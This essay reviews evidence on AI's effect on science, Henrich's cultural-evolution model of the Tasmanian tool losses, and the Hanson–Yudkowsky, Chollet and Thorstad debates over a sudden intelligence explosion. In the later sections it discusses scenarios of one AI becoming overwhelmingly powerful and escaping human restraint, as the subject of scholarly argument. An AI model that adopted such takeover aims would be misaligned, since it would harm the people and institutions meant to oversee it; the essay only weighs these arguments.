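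If this is right, the effect of AI will depend on what it produces. A conformist field can still adopt a method that works on the first try, but it may ignore a subtle theoretical argument even if the argument is correct. Limited attention is also one of the few social obstacles that resemble a shortage of intelligence. Software can rely less on fame to judge papers if it reads all 100,000 of them, but it will make the problem worse if it picks out the most-cited ones for its users.

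### What scientists have done with AI so far

Scientists have used some form of AI for decades, so it is possible to look at what happened. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which *Nature* published in January 2026, analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods as well as use them. (James Evans took part in both this study and the one on large fields, so the two are not independent voices.)

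Because 41 million papers were too many to read, the team trained BERT, a small language model from before the chatbot era, to recognize AI research from titles and abstracts. They trained it on papers from AI journals and conferences, with randomly chosen other papers as contrast. Twelve experts then labeled a sample of 1,320 papers without seeing the model's answers. The model's F1 score against their labels was 0.875, where 1 is perfect and the score falls when the model flags papers wrongly or misses papers it should have flagged. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

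On average, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. But as a group, papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics, and the papers that built on them cited each other less.

The career figures are the easiest to misread because, as the blog post *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* points out, they are associations. Ambitious scientists with large grants, good programmers and plenty of data are more likely to try AI, and would publish more than others even without it. The way Hao and colleagues sort scientists in their analysis of careers may also inflate the difference. They group scientists by whether they have published AI papers, and someone who publishes a lot has more chances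 to have done so. Suppose AI made no difference to productivity and every paper had the same 0.75 percent chance of using it. A scientist with 5 papers would have a 3.7 percent chance of counting as an AI user, and a scientist with 50 papers would have a 31 percent chance. AI users would look much more productive even though AI had not helped them.

When Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, the advantage remained. They take this as a sign that AI itself contributes, which is plausible. But scientists with similar records at 30 can differ greatly in energy and funding afterward, and the team concedes that it can't fully establish cause and effect.

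To measure breadth, they used a language model that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random and found the average position *c* of their points *p*. Then they took the distance from *c* to the farthest point:

knowledge extent = max ‖*p* − *c*‖

They did the same for 1,000 non-AI papers and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers, which means they are a little less spread out than other papers. The abstract describes this as a shrinking of the "collective volume of scientific topics," but the figure is not a count of topics that disappeared. The difference appears in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of about 200 subfields, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

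The smaller spread among AI papers doesn't necessarily mean that AI narrows science. Any group of papers that share a method will probably look more alike than papers in general, partly because their abstracts use the same words. Papers that use electron microscopes might well be less spread out than other papers, but few people would conclude that the microscope made science narrower. It would be more worrying if a whole field narrowed as its members took up AI, but a comparison between AI papers and other papers can't show that.

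Hao and colleagues also found that follow-on engagement was 22 percent lower around AI papers. To measure it, they take all possible pairs of later papers that cite the same original and calculate the share in which one paper cites the other. Suppose ten papers cite a study of earthquakes. They form 45 pairs, and if nine of those pairs are linked by a citation, engagement is 20 percent. Engagement 22 percent lower would mean about seven linked pairs instead of nine. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" around popular topics, where researchers work on overlapping problems without taking notice of each other.

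At least part of this could have a more innocent explanation, since a useful AI method may attract a cardiologist, a geologist and a chemist, who have no reason to cite one another. One of the team's findings fits this explanation. Although AI papers as a group lie closer together, the papers that cite a given AI paper range slightly more widely, by 3.46 percent, than those that cite a non-AI paper.

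The team's best clue about the cause is that AI use was more common where data were plentiful, while it was almost unrelated to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. A program that learns patterns from thousands of scans is useless for a question on which nobody has collected data, so scientists who want results will move toward topics that already have plenty. Conformity may add to this movement, but it could happen without conformity.

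The study also gives only limited evidence about present and future AI. Among the most common methods in its sample are support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. Hao and colleagues date the era of generative AI, which includes chatbots, from 2023, so it covers only about the last two years of a 45-year period. They find similar patterns in those years but call this analysis preliminary. Their classifier also detects only AI use mentioned in a title or abstract, so it may miss a biologist who asks a chatbot for ideas or has it write the analysis code. Systems that can propose an experiment and help run it would depend less on existing data. Hao and colleagues recommend building AI that helps scientists gather new kinds of data.

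### More papers without more progress

In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor take the argument further. They start from a "production-progress paradox": the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. If production doesn't limit progress, AI that helps people produce more papers won't speed up progress. They compare using AI this way to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

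Drawing on Chu and Evans, they also think AI could do harm. Universities reward researchers for publishing often, so researchers will use AI to publish more, and new ideas will be even harder to notice. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, each of whom writes two papers a year and reads 100 new ones. The average paper gets 50 readers, or 5 percent of the field. If the field grows to 10,000 researchers with the same habits, the average paper still gets 50 readers, but that is only 0.5 percent of the field, so it is harder for any idea to become common knowledge. If AI then triples everyone's output and nobody reads more, the average paper gets about 17 readers. Past growth in the number of researchers made each paper's readers a smaller share of the field, but AI used this way would also reduce their number. If AI lets people take in three times as many papers, the average returns to 50.

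Narayanan and Kapoor have other concerns that don't depend on overcrowding. Machine learning is easy to use but hard to use correctly, and they count more than 600 papers in 30 fields with errors caused by its misuse. Of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none led to a tool that doctors could use. AI might also keep scientists using bad theories. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the center of the universe predicted the planets' motions well by adding small circles, called epicycles, to the orbits whenever the predictions failed. The theory that placed the Sun at the center was no more accurate at first, but it replaced the older one because it was simpler. If software makes excellent predictions, scientists could have less reason to look for a simpler theory.

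The argument about errors is the best supported of these, since the errors have already happened. The argument about overproduction depends on why research slowed down. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that easy discoveries are running out, because new fields keep opening up with their own easy discoveries. That is a fair point about science as a whole, but it doesn't explain why the same goal in chips or crops has required more effort every decade. Some of their evidence is also ambiguous. In 1970, about 90 percent of Nobel-winning discoveries were less than 20 years old, and by 2015 only half were. Either great discoveries have become rarer or the profession takes longer to recognize them, and only the second would suggest a problem with attention.

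They don't think decline is inevitable. AI can also look for mistakes in published papers, and some people are already building tools for this. They suggest that if AI makes papers easy enough to produce, universities may have to stop counting them, because a committee can't learn much from a list of 100 papers a year if anyone can produce that many. AI would then have damaged a bad system enough that universities had to replace it, though the replacement could be bad too.

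A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay changes the subject. It opens with AI leaders' predictions, such as a century of progress in a decade, but then discusses AI much like the language models of July 2025. The leaders were talking about very different future systems. Researchers who use a chatbot to write papers faster still need tenure and have limited time to read, but an AI that does research by itself would have neither problem.

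This reply is correct about the essay's scope. Evidence about people who use tools under old incentives reveals little about machines that do the research themselves. Such machines are harder to dismiss as speculation than they were in July 2025, now that AI writes most of the software at the leading AI companies. But the reply doesn't show that autonomous researchers would avoid crowding around established work. Their developers may train them to produce what human reviewers like, and AI agents can conform to one another. They would still need people to give them laboratory time, money and permission to act on their results.

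How much this matters depends on how easily others can check the work. If an autonomous system designs an enzyme that does something new, a skeptical biologist can order a sample and test it within weeks. If the system proposes a theory of aging that would take ten years of experiments to confirm, those experiments have to compete for the same grants as everyone else's, and the review panel may include supporters of the old theory.

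## Lost tools in Tasmania and the size of communities

Culture looks like an obstacle to invention when scientists defer to famous papers. But researchers in cultural evolution usually start with much smaller societies, where people need what others taught them to survive a winter. They use the term "cumulative culture" for knowledge that builds up over generations and that no individual could have invented alone. Their best-known case is Tasmania, where this knowledge seems to have shrunk.

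People walked from mainland Australia to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge, and the Tasmanians were isolated until Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century. By then they had only about 24 kinds of tools (Henrich 2004, *Demography and Cultural Evolution*). Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometers to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

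Tasmanians had once made more. Their bone tools go back at least 18,000 years. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. A few centuries later there were none. Stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period. Fish seem to have supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate 8,000 to 5,000 years ago, but fish bones vanish from the record by 3,800 years ago. When Europeans later offered Tasmanians fish, the Tasmanians reacted with disgust.

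The archaeologist Rhys Jones wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind" in Tasmania. Henrich disagreed and assumed that all human groups have the same mental abilities. He also doubted that the Tasmanians had simply given up tools they didn't need. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived on a similar cold coast and hunted similar animals, but they had bows, seal nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. One of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had kept in touch with larger groups to the north. Henrich concluded that the Tasmanians lost tools because they had too few people to learn from.

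### How a smaller group could lose a skill

Suppose *N* people try to learn to make fishing nets by copying the best net maker of the previous generation. Most do worse, because they can't see everything the expert does or why. The most common result falls short of the expert's skill by an amount α. β measures how widely results vary between learners. Because they vary, a lucky or inventive learner occasionally does better than the expert.

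Henrich gave these results a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its average lies βε above its peak, where ε is about 0.577. The best of *N* people drawn from it is, on average, β ln *N* better than the average person. Each generation therefore gains by copying the best person instead of an average one, and loses by copying badly:

gain from choosing the best = β ln *N*

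average error in copying = −α + βε

Together they give the change in average skill per generation:

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens when the number of learners is

*N*\* = *e*^(α/β − ε)

If α/β is 7, then *N*\* = *e*^6.423, or about 616 people. At that ratio only about one learner in 1,100 outdoes the expert, but in a group of 616 these successes are just enough to make up for everyone else's mistakes. A larger group makes better nets over time, while a smaller group's nets get worse until people turn to something easier.

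Jones estimated that about 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans came. Henrich left out children, older people and the sex that didn't practice a given craft, and arrived at about 800 learners. The table shows the formula's results for three levels of difficulty if the pool of learners had once been 4,000.

| α/β | Learners needed (*N*\*) | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
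|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.87β | +0.26β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87β | −0.74β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.74β |

The smaller group still improves at the easiest skill, only more slowly, but it now gets worse at the middle skill instead of better. This would explain how stone tools could improve while other tools disappeared, and why nobody brought the lost tools back for good. A clever person might reinvent one, but the next generation would copy it badly and lose it again.

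Nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian tool, so the model can fit almost any pattern of losses after the fact. Henrich also assumed that intelligence was constant, so the model doesn't show that it is unimportant. If smarter learners made fewer copying mistakes, lowering α/β from 8 to 7, the group would need 616 people instead of 1,674, and 800 would be enough. Adding people has little effect in comparison, because the model uses only the logarithm of *N*. Doubling the number of learners adds just 0.69β per generation, however large the group already is.

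### Did the Tasmanians lose their hardest skills?

If the model explains Tasmania, the skills that disappeared should have been the hardest to learn. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that they weren't. By their account, bone points are the only artifacts that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues consider harder. They also call the boats seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along while swimming in cold water.

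It is also in doubt whether Tasmanians ever fished. Everett Bassett has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replied that later layers still contain seal bones but no fish bones. He added that it would be equally puzzling if Tasmanians had never fished, since their mainland neighbors did. But if they never fished, fishing isn't an example of a skill they lost.

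Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to Vaesen in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left the Tasmanian record for a separate paper and argued that little in the theory depends on it. They may be right, but if the only certain loss is a tool that was easy to make, Tasmania is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as evidence for it.

Vaesen and colleagues also object to the way people learn in the model. In small societies, they argue, children learn mostly from their parents, and simulations in which people copy only their parents, or only the most common behavior, show no link between population size and skill. Henrich and colleagues answered that foragers do learn from experts too. The Aka of Central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Henrich's 2004 paper had already allowed for a mixture. If people copy the best person a share *p* of the time and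 their parents otherwise, the equation becomes

Δz = *p*[−α + β(ε + ln *N*)]

Change is slower, but the number of people needed stays the same. This answers the simulations well, but it relies on an unstated assumption. In the equation, skill never changes when *p* is zero, which requires that children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. Changing that assumption shows that the way people learn can matter far more than how many of them there are. If children lose as much as when they copy an expert, half of all learning comes from parents, and skills are spread as widely as before, the threshold for α/β = 7 rises from 616 people to about 379,000.

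### Comparing toolkits across societies

One island is too little evidence, so anthropologists have compared many societies. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd studied the fishing and shellfishing gear of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They scored each tool by its number of working parts. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Islands with more people, such as Hawaii with 275,000, had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Ten is a small sample, but islands suit the question well because it is easier to tell which groups were in contact.

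A larger comparison supports the same conclusion for people who grow food or keep animals. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard and colleagues (2013) found that population size accounted for 39 percent of the variation in the total number of tool parts among 40 such groups. The risk of running out of food did not help to predict that number.

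Among hunter-gatherers the results are nearly the reverse. *Tool use as adaptation* summarizes a study of North American groups in which environmental risk predicted toolkits better than population size did. The idea is that people put more work into specialized tools where a failed hunt can mean starvation. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two found that population mattered, and both were studies of food producers. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) argues that all the hunter-gatherer data support the risk explanation.

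Henrich and colleagues reply that these studies counted the wrong people. Their theory depends on how many people share information, and a band of 300 that visits and trades with its neighbors may be learning from thousands. This is a reasonable objection to using census figures for groups on a continent, but it also makes the theory hard to refute until someone measures the contact between groups.

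Environmental risk could explain Henrich's comparison of Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego as well as population does, since Tierra del Fuego was colder and its people had more elaborate tools. It is a weaker explanation for the difference between Tasmania and the Australian mainland, where the climate was milder but people had far more tools. Isolation fits that difference better. Isolation also fits the case of the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest food-getting tools.

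### Group size in the laboratory

Researchers can set group size in experiments. Henrich and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Maxime Derex and others as a laboratory demonstration of the Tasmanian effect. *Complexity and technological evolution* accepts it as evidence that larger groups help people keep a technology, but notes that it did not test whether larger groups make technology more complex.

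An experiment with paper planes went against the theory. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay and colleagues (2019) had people learn from one, two or four earlier participants over several generations. Learners with more people to copy had access to better planes, but of the three groups, only those with one person to copy improved their flight distance, and they improved about as much as people working alone. The researchers suspect that seeing too many planes overloaded people's memory and made it harder to pick out the best one to copy.

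This counts against the idea that more models always help, but less strongly against Henrich's account of Tasmania. His theory mainly concerns tools such as nets and bows, and he had made an exception for simple technologies that individuals can work out by trial and error. A paper plane fits that exception, because people can improve it by throwing it and adjusting the folds. Four models is also far fewer than 616.

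### Explorers who starved among well-fed neighbors

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, draw a different kind of evidence from what they call "the lost European explorer experiment." In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find a sea route north of Canada with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short, the men tried to walk out, and all of them died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people whose name for the island's main harbor means "lots of fat," had lived there for almost a thousand years.

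The American lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men into the forests of Panama in 1854, after ignoring advice from the local Cuna. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes how they broke their fishhook and couldn't make another, and how they poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. They also fired guns to signal to each other, but the shots weren't heard. The Cuna used drums, because low sounds carry farther through forest. Six men died before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

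Slate Star Codex's review of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* concludes that smart locals can't have reasoned their way to these skills, or smart explorers could have done so too. That doesn't follow, because people may have reasoned carefully about each small improvement over a thousand years, and nobody could repeat all of that in two winters. The comparison is also unfair to Franklin's crew in some ways, since well over a hundred sick men needed food at once in a place where the Inuit hunted in small groups.

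Still, the explorers were of ordinary intelligence and desperate to live, and that wasn't enough to save them. The Norwegian Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904, but he learned from the Netsilik how to sew skin clothes, catch seals and drive dog sleds. His crew survived. An explorer had to be willing to ask for this knowledge, but learning it took far less time than discovering it would have.

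The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland also lost such knowledge. An epidemic in the 1820s seems to have killed many of their older members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows but could not make them. They lived without these tools for about 40 years, and their population declined even though fish were plentiful in nearby streams. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the missing tools, which the Polar Inuit adopted at once.

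The Polar Inuit case is better documented than Tasmania, but the experts died suddenly, before they could teach the young, whereas in Henrich's model skills decline slowly through bad copying. More intelligence might also have made the most difference for the Polar Inuit, because they knew what a kayak was and what it was for, and lacked only the method of building one. A much better engineer might have worked out the method using people's memories of kayaks and the driftwood they had.

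### Manioc and the limits of reasoning

If people often can't work out why their methods succeed, they may be wise to follow tradition without understanding it. Henrich's favorite example is manioc, a starchy root whose bitter varieties contain cyanide. *Tradition is smarter than you are*, from The Scholar's Stage, reprints his account of the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon, who scrape, grate and wash the root, boil the liquid, and let the fiber and starch sit for two days before baking them. This takes the women about a quarter of the day. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but small amounts of cyanide would remain and damage the nerves or thyroid over years. A mother who dropped the steps that seemed pointless would slowly poison her family. The Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Tukanoans' methods,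 and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem in Africa.

Hoffman, in *Reason isn't magic*, thinks the comparison is unfair. Manioc grows where other crops fail, so it may have saved more Africans from hunger than it harmed, and nobody has weighed the illness against the hours of labor saved. Henrich also compares hundreds of years of trial and error with perhaps a day's thought by people who were just trying to get by, and he picked a case in which the harm is unusually hard to notice. A fair test of reasoning would also count the times it improved on tradition.

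Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, question whether the Tukanoans act on faith. The laborious early steps remove the bitterness and prevent sudden sickness, which anyone can notice. The two days of waiting are more puzzling, but they take almost no effort. Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich relied on, told Mercier and Morin that waiting gives the bread a sourdough flavor and a texture that people prefer. They admit that Tukanoans may like the flavor only because they grew up with it, in which case conformity could still have come first.

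These criticisms weaken the claim that people copy blindly more than the claim that they depend on their predecessors. A commenter on the copy that Hoffman posted to the forum LessWrong as Benquo (2019) accepts that people depend on their predecessors but rejects the idea that they copy blindly. The commenter thinks traditions improve because people tinker, see what works and keep it. In a review of Henrich's book, the philosopher Ellen Clarke and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes were sympathetic to the general picture but wanted more detail about the mental processes and the kind of selection involved.

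### What conformity protects and what it prevents

Cornmeal may be a better example of blind tradition than manioc. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to it, which releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents pellagra. When Henrich's sources asked people about the ash, the people said that adding it was just their "custom" and not necessary. Someone who trusted only what they could explain might well have left it out.

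Conformity can also reduce mistakes. Henrich and colleagues describe a young hunter who picks out the three best hunters and does whatever most of them do. This filters out any one expert's bad habits, which lowers α in the model, but it also filters out good ideas that only one of them has had, which lowers β. The group size needed to maintain a skill depends heavily on the balance between these effects. Starting from α/β = 7, about 60 learners are enough if conformity cuts α by half and β by a quarter, but about 20,400 are needed if it cuts α by a quarter and β by half.

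Contact between groups has a similar drawback. Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna call a connected population a "collective brain" because they regard the whole network as the source of its inventions. But they think too much connection can make everyone settle on the same inferior solution. Their example is the electric car, which made up more than a third of American car production in 1900 but largely vanished after Ford's cheaper Model T appeared in 1908. For a century, few people worked on improving electric cars. Partly separate groups can each develop their own approach long enough to find out how good it is, which may matter for AI agents too.

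Tradition is also a worse guide when conditions change quickly. The Scholar's Stage argues that customs suited to one stage of the demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates, may not fit the next, which can arrive within two or three generations. It adds that people cannot tell useful customs from accidental ones. Testing now makes this possible for manioc processing. Dufour's team measured the cyanide left after each stage. A cook with such a test could drop a step and learn within days whether it mattered, instead of waiting decades to see whether her children fell ill.

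## Humans and chimpanzees

The Tasmanians, the Netsilik and Franklin's sailors had the same kind of brain, so comparing them shows much about the effects of culture but little about those of a better brain. People who expect superintelligence therefore compare humans with chimpanzees. The two lineages split about six million years ago, according to Woods and Hare's *Out of Our Minds*. Humans have since spread over nearly all the land on Earth, and chimpanzees' survival now depends on human decisions. If a fairly small change in brains caused this, a similar change in machines might leave human institutions about as able to restrain AI as chimpanzees are to stop people from building a road through their forest.

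### Four chimpanzees and one human

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began the best-known debate on this argument in 2008, on a blog they shared. It later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson is an economist, and Yudkowsky helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of AI. They disagreed about whether a single AI could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful by improving its own design. Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent, and Hanson put it below 1 percent.

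Yudkowsky pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human brain, but four chimpanzees do not equal one human. Similarly, 10,000 researchers can't do in a year what 100 can do in a century. More minds, more time, bigger brains and better-designed brains each bring different returns, and we can't infer one return from another. If he is right, the eighteenfold rise in chip research since 1971 is weak evidence about superintelligence, because it only added more human minds.

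In *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), two imaginary observers discuss early humans. The skeptic expects chimpanzees to keep up with humans, arguing that they share 95 percent of our genes and so should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. The skeptic adds that even a partner who is worse at everything usually has something worth trading for. The believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than anything it could offer in return is worth. Yudkowsky worries that humans could end up in the chimpanzee's position.

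*Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011) argues that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees by accumulating knowledge through culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of the traits that support it. Language let humans pass on knowledge more precisely, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for it. A modest difference in brains could put one species over this threshold and leave its close relatives below it.

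Hanson also thinks the gap grew so wide because chimpanzees couldn't copy what humans had. When some humans took up farming and later industry, their neighbors could imitate them and share in the gains. He expects AI improvements to spread between developers in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that even if AIs copied better mental software from each other, humans couldn't install it in their own heads.

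Neither man's argument requires the change in brains to have been large. Hanson later told the research group AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that culture and language seem to have come from several modest improvements. He said that evidence of important differences in design between human and other primate brains would influence his view. So the small size of the change doesn't settle the argument, which depends on whether the change mainly made people better at solving problems or better at learning from each other.

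It must have done at least some of the second. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her alongside their baby son, but she never learned to speak. Living among people who know things isn't enough without a brain that can absorb what they know. Franklin's men had such brains but died because they lacked the local knowledge. Brains and knowledge are each nearly useless without the other, so there is no good way to say what share of human success is due to brains.

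Hanson's account also doesn't rule out another sudden jump. A commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* objected that building the first capable AI would be like creating the first humans in a world of chimpanzees, then giving them cheap computing power on which to develop a culture. But today's AI systems already learn from human writing, which chimpanzees can't do. The analogy holds only if there is a further threshold that humans haven't crossed, and nobody has identified one.

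The two also disagreed about what would make an AI capable. Yudkowsky expected it to be a few deep insights into how to design a mind, while Hanson expected it to be a mass of knowledge and small improvements. Even 20 insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it only about a million times (2^20), which Hanson thought was far too little for one project to overtake the world. The AI of the 2020s fits Hanson's view better in one respect, since it learned from a vast amount of text and took far more than a small team with a clever idea to build. But Hanson had hopes for Cyc, a project to give a computer a large store of common knowledge, and systems that use general learning methods have done much better.

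### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, made a more sweeping argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion." He thinks most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, science and other people. As evidence, he says that children who grow up without human company never acquire normal language, and that people with very high IQs rarely have achievements to match. He concludes that a superhuman brain in today's world would do about as well as a smart person, and that building a better AI would take a whole civilization rather than a single AI.

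Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He usually tests arguments of this kind by asking why they don't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, who also depend on their surroundings.

Chollet's weakest argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when one averages over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this use of it "not a promising sign." Yudkowsky explained why with a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a simple rule puts the probability that the next toss is heads at

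(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a probability of 151/227, or about two thirds, that the next toss is heads. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, the rule would be useless, since even a thousand heads in a row wouldn't help predict the next toss. But the real world has patterns, and some minds can learn more kinds of pattern than others.

Yudkowsky argued that neglected children show a need for company, but not how much of human thinking comes from outside, because brains evolved to rely on whatever is always present. The part of the brain that handles vision needs light in childhood to develop properly, but light doesn't contain the instructions for seeing. He also thinks the range of human IQ is a poor guide to what is possible, because all people have the same basic design, and Einstein can't have had a mental organ that other people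 lack. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten.

Yudkowsky's favorite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days without studying human games and surpassed everything people had learned about it. But Go has fixed rules, so the program could produce as much experience as it needed by playing against itself. *Limits to Learning* calls it a mistake to generalize from this to the rest of the world, where someone has to gather the data. It asks whether a reader would rather have an IQ of 200 or all the research papers of the next 50 years. Although someone would first have to write the papers, most people would probably do more with them than with the higher IQ.

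Another of Yudkowsky's examples is an online chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together with help from four chess masters. This is good evidence that a group's intelligence isn't simply the sum of its members' intelligence. It is much weaker evidence against the importance of culture, because Kasparov had spent his life learning from other players' games.

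Chollet also wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but use ordinary computers, and guessed that progress would be 50 times faster. The formula for bottlenecks gives that speedup only if thinking takes up 98 percent of the work. Yudkowsky answers that such researchers would choose smaller experiments, but his guess depends on how far they could shrink the experiments and still learn what they wanted.

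### Whether evolution overlooked culture

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the apparently sudden rise of humans is no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI. Evolution selected chimpanzees for having surviving offspring, which hardly depends on doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once culture began to help with survival and reproduction, the ability for it rose quickly. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they should find such improvements one by one.

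In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gave only a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and only a 30 percent chance that AI developers will keep finding all the simple, powerful improvements available to them. A field can miss an important idea, as when researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticized them. If computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone tries it.

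He considered three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave 45 percent to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that evolution didn't directly select for it, and 15 percent to its being too complex for them to evolve. The remaining 40 percent went to the possibility that culture isn't very useful to an animal that copies badly. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *q*, the skill passes through an average of

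1 / (1 − *q*)

attempts before someone fails. This is 10 attempts at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Small improvements in copying can thus make culture far more valuable, and no oversight by evolution is necessary to explain a sudden rise. But a commenter pointed out that some skills are easier to copy than others. The number of skills a group can keep may grow smoothly even if each one has a sharp threshold.

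Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that Ngo had focused too much on how clever evolution or AI developers are, rather than on what they select for. For example, someone who studies physics for years may then learn abstract algebra very quickly. This doesn't mean they had been studying badly, because algebra wasn't the goal. Ngo answered that culture eventually helps a species survive, so one can just as well say that evolution was slow to find something useful.

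This disagreement is narrower than it seems because, as Ngo notes, Christiano also expects AI to advance much faster than in mainstream forecasts. But the difference would matter to institutions, because regulators can learn from a series of increasingly capable systems but would have little chance to do so if AI advanced in a single jump.

In a separate discussion of Henrich's theory, Shah argued that AI may not need culture in the way humans do. People have to learn from others because their lives are short and brains become rapidly harder to sustain as they get larger. An AI doesn't have to age or die and is comparatively easy to enlarge, so one system might accumulate what takes humans many generations. Shah added that in practice AI would still learn from others, to use what people already know. This is a good reply to the claim that AI must repeat human history, but it doesn't remove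 the need for slow experiments.

### Thorstad on the intelligence explosion

An AI that improved itself might not need much help from human culture, if the improvement continued. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it would. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines a model by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

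Optimization power is the amount and quality of the effort that goes into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort one more unit of intelligence takes. If the AI does the work itself, its optimization power may rise in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. Everything then depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Rate of change | Result |
|---|---|---|
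| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | *cI*² | Infinite in a finite time |
| Stays the same | *cI* | Exponential growth |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | *c* | Steady, linear growth |

In Bostrom's example of the first case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. He supported the example by assuming that computing power had been doubling with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was rising steeply, and that recalcitrance was rising with it.

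Thorstad raises five objections to the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion. First, the claim is extraordinary and needs unusually strong evidence. Second, good ideas get harder to find, and he thinks this comes from the problems themselves, so it would affect machines too. Third, bottlenecks remain, and in his example they limit the gain to a factor of ten. Fourth, energy, money and the laws of physics set limits. Fifth, intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

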